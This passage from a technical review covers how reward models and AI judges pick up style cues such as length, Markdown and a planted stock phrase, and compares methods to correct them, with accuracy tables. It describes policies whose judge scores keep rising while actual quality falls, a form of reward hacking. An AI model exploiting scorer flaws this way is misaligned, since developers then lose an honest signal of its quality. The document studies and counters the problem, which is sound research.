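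They then used the judges to train story-writing models. In seven of eight matched settings, the writer trained by a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge during training than the writer trained by a reasoning judge. The ratings use the Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses, as in chess. When the judges and writers had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by a verdict-only judge peaked at 961, while the one trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501.

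At that point, a writer trained with an untrained reasoning judge had a rating of 542. The untrained judge produced a better writer than the trained judge did, although it had matched the gold judge on 60.0% of fixed pairs, compared with 83.2% for the trained judge. In some cases, a partly trained judge also produced a better writer than a fully trained, more accurate judge did.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, so these results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The gold judge also gives only verdicts, so it may share some errors with the verdict-only judges. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The gold judge's 79% agreement with the Reddit votes was measured on stories written by people, so it is unclear whether human readers would agree with its verdicts on the optimised stories.

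*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Ranking depends only on which score is higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can rank three answers correctly but give the policy very little signal to learn from.

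Accuracy seems to be a better guide to a reward model's usefulness when the models being compared differ only in size or amount of training data. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two such models with the same loss on held-out pairs work equally well when outputs are optimised for their scores. Raychev and colleagues found that larger verdict-only judges trained better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer. But when reward models differ in design, training method or starting model, the more accurate one may not be the better reward.

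The drop from 803 to 501 also shows that a developer needs to know when to stop training. The judge's scores can keep rising after quality has begun to fall, so finding the point of highest quality requires separate judgements, for example from readers who compare stories from different stages of training.

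## Attempts to make learned taste transfer better

If changing one thing in training restores a scorer's accuracy on a new style, that thing was probably part of why the scorer failed. But the change may instead have added a second error that cancels the first on average. For example, a teacher who overrates long history essays might respond to criticism by marking down long essays in every subject. The average bias would shrink, but the marks in each subject could still be wrong.

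### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues call their method patterning. It keeps the training answers but changes how much each preference pair counts:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way.
2. Make 400 slightly altered copies of it that still fit the training data well.
3. For each training pair, check whether the copies that do better on that pair also do better or worse on each RM-Bench split. This estimates what giving the pair more weight would do.
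4. Choose a target, here worse results on Easy and better ones on Normal and Hard, and solve for the weights that should produce it.
5. Train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

About 5% of the weights were negative. Wang and colleagues swapped the labels for these pairs, so the new model learned to prefer the answer that had originally lost.

The table shows accuracy on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, in that order. The first version of patterning had one target for each split, and the second had a separate target for each split in each subject.

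| Questions | Before | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 73.2 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 74.3 / 65.9 | 88.5 / 77.7 / 42.0 |
| Code | 73.0 / 52.2 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 52.9 / 29.4 | 70.9 / 52.0 / 31.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 / 60.6 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 58.4 / 35.2 | 71.5 / 58.8 / 44.1 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 / 98.6 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.4 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.0 / 97.7 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 / 92.2 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 75.4 / 89.1 | 94.6 / 93.2 / 84.7 |
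| Overall | 87.6 / 70.6 / 42.4 | 73.6 / 69.1 / 56.6 | 82.0 / 71.2 / 52.6 |

With three targets, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The original model got many Easy pairs right only by favouring elaborate answers, so removing that bias should lower Easy accuracy. A scorer that judged content equally well without the bias would get about 70.6%, the original Normal score, on all three splits, which would raise the average from 66.9% to 70.6%. The actual average fell to 66.4%, so the method didn't cleanly remove the bias.

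The bias hardly changed in code. It shrank in mathematics but remained large, and it reversed in safety questions that deserve an answer, where Hard accuracy is now 37 points above Easy accuracy. The overall figures combine a remaining preference for elaborate answers in some subjects with a new preference for plain answers in these safety questions.

Easy and Hard accuracy are now almost equal on Chat, which makes it look like the best result, but both are more than 8 points below Normal accuracy. Style probably still raises some scores and lowers others, with these errors now balancing out.

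Wang and colleagues traced most of the safety problem to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was ranked below an answer at least twice as long. These pairs teach a model to help with harmless requests that sound dangerous, but they also reward length. Patterning gave them an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and reversed the labels of 27% of them. When they reset these weights to 1, Easy accuracy on the affected safety questions recovered from 52.2% to 83.0%, and the overall gain on Hard remained. Because they changed only this group of pairs, the result is good evidence about the cause.

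The fifteen-target version avoided the safety problem but reversed the labels of 18% of the training pairs. On RM-Bench, the benchmark it was designed to improve on, it raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the overall average by 1.7. But it lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the three-target version. This suggests that some of the improvement was specific to RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 isn't a fully independent check, because Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their targets.

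They also tried setting the weights by length alone. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points. Length in the training data can evidently shift the scorer's bias substantially in either direction. They didn't tune the strength of this correction, so a weaker version might have done better.

Calculating the effects of all the training pairs took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. The resulting weights can be reused to some extent in other models. Those calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. So the training pairs are part of the cause, but their effect also depends on the model trained on them.

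SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues published earlier in 2026, needs no retraining. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into simpler features, to find the features that respond to Markdown. It then suppresses them while the model is scoring. According to Wang and colleagues, its best result in the main tests was a 10.3-point gain on Hard, with a 5.5-point loss on Easy and a 1.6-point gain overall. This suggests that formatting directly causes some wrong rankings. However, someone had to suspect Markdown first, and suppressing those features could also stop a scorer from recognising a bulleted list when the user has asked for one.

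### Penalising unwanted changes

Instead of targeting a particular bias, developers can penalise a scorer for reacting to changes that shouldn't matter. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every answer in a dataset of rated conversations, then trained a reward model to minimise

(score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)².

Suppose an answer has a human rating of 3, and the model scores the answer 3 but its paraphrase 2. The first term of the loss is zero, but the second adds 10, so training pulls the two scores together.

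They tested the model on reWordBench, whose changes go well beyond paraphrases. The table compares ordinary training with the penalty, in percent.

| Items | Original text: ordinary / penalty | Changed text: ordinary / penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 90.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 / 66.4 | 54.1 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 78.9 | 75.3 / 73.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6 / 84.9 | 65.9 / 69.1 |

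In chat, the drop in accuracy caused by the changes shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from higher accuracy on the changed text and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the original. In safety, the drop also shrank, but this was no benefit because accuracy fell on both the original and the changed text.

The gains on changed text extended to mathematics and code, and to changes other than paraphrasing, although the only changes in the model's training data were paraphrases of open-ended conversations. Sensitivity to exact wording therefore seems to contribute to several of the failures in reWordBench. But part of the benefit came from having more varied text. When Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same ratings as the originals, accuracy on changed chat items rose to 80.8%, a gain more than half as large as the full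 improvement.

They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. A language model preferred the choices of the reward model with the penalty in up to 59% of cases. The same language model had written the paraphrases, so human readers might not agree with its judgments.

Le and colleagues penalise changes inside the network. They suspected that training on one preference dataset damages general features that a language model has already learned and that would help on other datasets. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and uses the loss

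preference loss + λ × (drift on the first answer + drift on the second).

Drift is the average squared difference between the two models' internal numbers for an answer, taken from the last layer. The penalty worked best at the weakest of the three settings tested, λ = 0.0001. It adds about 14% to the training time.

ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other ways of training a strong model on a weak teacher's labels. Its clearest success was with a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where it beat the weak teacher by 8.2 points, compared with 1.5 for basic training. Its accuracy was about 61%, the same as that of a model trained on the dataset's own labels.

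Simpler ways of limiting change also helped. On the same transfer, stopping training early gained 3.8 points over the teacher, and penalising changes to the network's weights gained 4.2. On UltraFeedback, the weight penalty gained 9.0 points, compared with 7.9 for ANCHOR. These results support the idea that ordinary training was overwriting something useful, but they don't show that the last layer is the best place to protect it.

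For the Qwen models, the same transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful still failed. The ANCHOR student was 2.6 points less accurate than its small teacher, while a student with basic training had matched the teacher. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer didn't fix this. The Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels also did poorly on Anthropic Helpful, so lost features are probably not the main obstacle. The two groups of annotators may have wanted different things, and preserving a model's features doesn't teach it what the second group wants.

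### Separating causes from cues

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which divides a reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only the first. Training limits how much information the first part can carry. A second predictor predicts people's choices from the other part, and training changes the network to make that predictor fail. Another training term requires the two parts together to retain the content of the original summary, so the network can't discard everything difficult.

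On datasets the models hadn't trained on, CausalRM averaged 85.6% in mathematics and 62.3% in dialogue, while an ordinary reward model averaged 83.0% and 59.7%. The gains are modest, but the tests cover nine datasets and don't target a particular bias.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by grouping preferred mathematics answers by length and comparing their average scores. CausalRM's averages varied little between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other models tended to score longer answers lower. This is the opposite of the usual bias in chat, so a fixed correction against long answers would have made those models worse. The test is weaker than rewriting the same answer at several lengths, because longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

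The flattery test uses a stock phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", in place of actual flattery. The researchers added the phrase to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, then among pairs where only one answer had the phrase, it was the preferred answer 94% of the time. They then tested the models on pairs in which each answer had a 30% chance of starting with the phrase, regardless of which was better.

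The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. A scorer that always chose the answer with the phrase when only one had it, and otherwise matched the ordinary model's original accuracy, would get about 62%, so the ordinary model had come to rely on the phrase almost completely. The phrase doesn't agree with a user's mistaken opinion or praise the user, so this result is weak evidence about flattery in the usual sense.

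It isn't obvious why CausalRM resists the phrase. The phrase predicts people's choices in the training data, and the method is designed to keep predictive information out of the part that the score can't use, so the score should be more likely to use the phrase. The limit on information probably helps, because InfoRM, an earlier method with a similar limit but no second part, lost only 4.0 points. Despite CausalRM's name, its training objective can't guarantee that the score relies only on causes of people's choices, since preference pairs alone don't reveal which predictive features are causes.

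InfoRM also did very badly when Yang and colleagues used it to train a policy. Its accuracy on familiar mathematics pairs was within 2 points of the ordinary reward model's, but its policy solved only 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary model's policy and 74.0% for CausalRM's. InfoRM had resisted one planted phrase, but it still made other errors under optimisation.

Another way to supply the missing information is to specify which qualities should matter. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities a good answer to each question needs, such as factual accuracy or relevance. Their method, Crome, then creates two kinds of training pairs. For the first, the language model makes an answer better or worse on a single quality, and Crome labels the better version as preferred. For the second,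 Crome attaches two answers to a question unrelated to either and labels them a tie.

Suppose a detailed recipe and a short one are both given as answers to a question about tax. Neither helps, so they should get the same score. The training loss penalizes a scorer that gives the longer recipe an extra point, even though nobody told the developers that length was a problem.

With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, Crome raised a Bradley-Terry reward model's average on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. Most of the gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons unrelated to the question, averaged 83.5% and beat Crome on the harder chat questions, 69.2% to 65.8%.

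Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench and tested a version of Crome that compares two answers directly. This version was the most accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy still fell 19.8% from its RewardBench score, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%, so much of its advantage on changed text came from better overall accuracy rather than lower sensitivity to the changes. These tests don't isolate the effects of length or flattery.

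The tied pairs seem to matter, because every version with some kind of tie did better than the version with only improved and worsened answers. Wang and colleagues also cite a proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model, adding pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features reduces the harm from those features.

### Finding failures and adding data

A developer who doesn't know which cues a scorer relies on can search for answers that it misjudges. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start with a language model trained to write answers people prefer. At each step, they choose from its most likely next words, favouring the one that lowers the reward model's score. If this works, the language model writes a good answer that gets a low score. They also try to produce bad answers with high scores, using a model trained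 on swapped preferences.

REFORM searches for new answers around the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones the reward model gets right most confidently. Earlier work had suggested that these pairs influence training most. REFORM keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other answer in the original pair. It then adds the new answer to the training data with the correct label and retrains the reward model. Each of these pairs can supply two new ones, and the larger of the two training sets grew by 10%, from 73,907 pairs to 81,297.

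The researchers tested four changes that they hadn't specified during the search: padding, repeated phrases, misspellings and capital letters. On average, accuracy dropped less than it did for ordinary reward models or RRM, except with capital letters. On unchanged text, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (about 3 and 9 of 512 test pairs).

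As in DAgger, the new examples come from the model's own mistakes, but no expert labels them. REFORM instead assumes that a well-trained language model still writes good answers when the search pushes it towards answers that score low. If an answer scores low because it is bad, training on it as a good answer would teach the scorer the wrong taste. Pathmanathan and Huang checked the answers with other language models and suggest that developers could have people label them. They don't claim that the repaired scorer handles every change of style.

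Skywork-Reward-V2, the most accurate approach on RM-Bench so far, is also the most expensive. People and language models selected its 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues reproduce its scores, shown here with those of their own unmodified model.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, about 75,000 pairs | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
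| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40-million-pair set | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Accuracy on Hard rises without any loss on Easy, unlike with patterning. The large gains on Normal help explain this, since wider gaps in content scores leave fewer rankings for a style bonus to change, whether or not the bonus itself has shrunk.

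The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model beats the Gemma model on Hard with about a fifteenth as many parameters, so better data can make up for a much smaller network. Model size and the base model also matter. Within the series, moving from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters adds 15 points on Hard, and starting from Llama instead of Qwen at the same size adds another 16. The scores also don't separate the effect of having more data from that of selecting it carefully. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Fein and colleagues that found persistent biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and agreement with the user across five reward models, including some from this series.

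### When the wanted style changes

Most of these methods depend on someone deciding in advance what should or shouldn't affect the score. Patterning needs a benchmark that exposes the bias, SteerRM needs a named formatting cue, and Crome needs a list of good qualities. The paraphrase penalty needs rewrites that deserve the same score. ANCHOR and CausalRM don't require a named bias, but they get no information about what a new group of users wants.

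Their main tests mostly change the text while keeping the correct ranking fixed, or switch to another dataset with no account of how its annotators' taste differs. Skywork-Reward-V2 is the exception, because Zhou and Li tested it on RMGAP. Its 8-billion-parameter Qwen version got only 70% of RMGAP's pairs right, compared with 85.7% on RM-Bench's Normal split. The two tests differ in difficulty, but training on 26 million pairs did not make the model reliable at following requests for a particular style.

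Some of the other methods might adapt to requests that call for different styles. Crome's ties apply only when the answers have nothing to do with the question, so a scorer trained on them could still reward a casual tone when a youth worker asks for one, but the list of qualities for that question would have to include tone. Patterning could use RMGAP's pairs as its target instead of RM-Bench's splits. It would then need training pairs in which different requests make different styles preferable, because reweighting can't add examples that are missing from the data.
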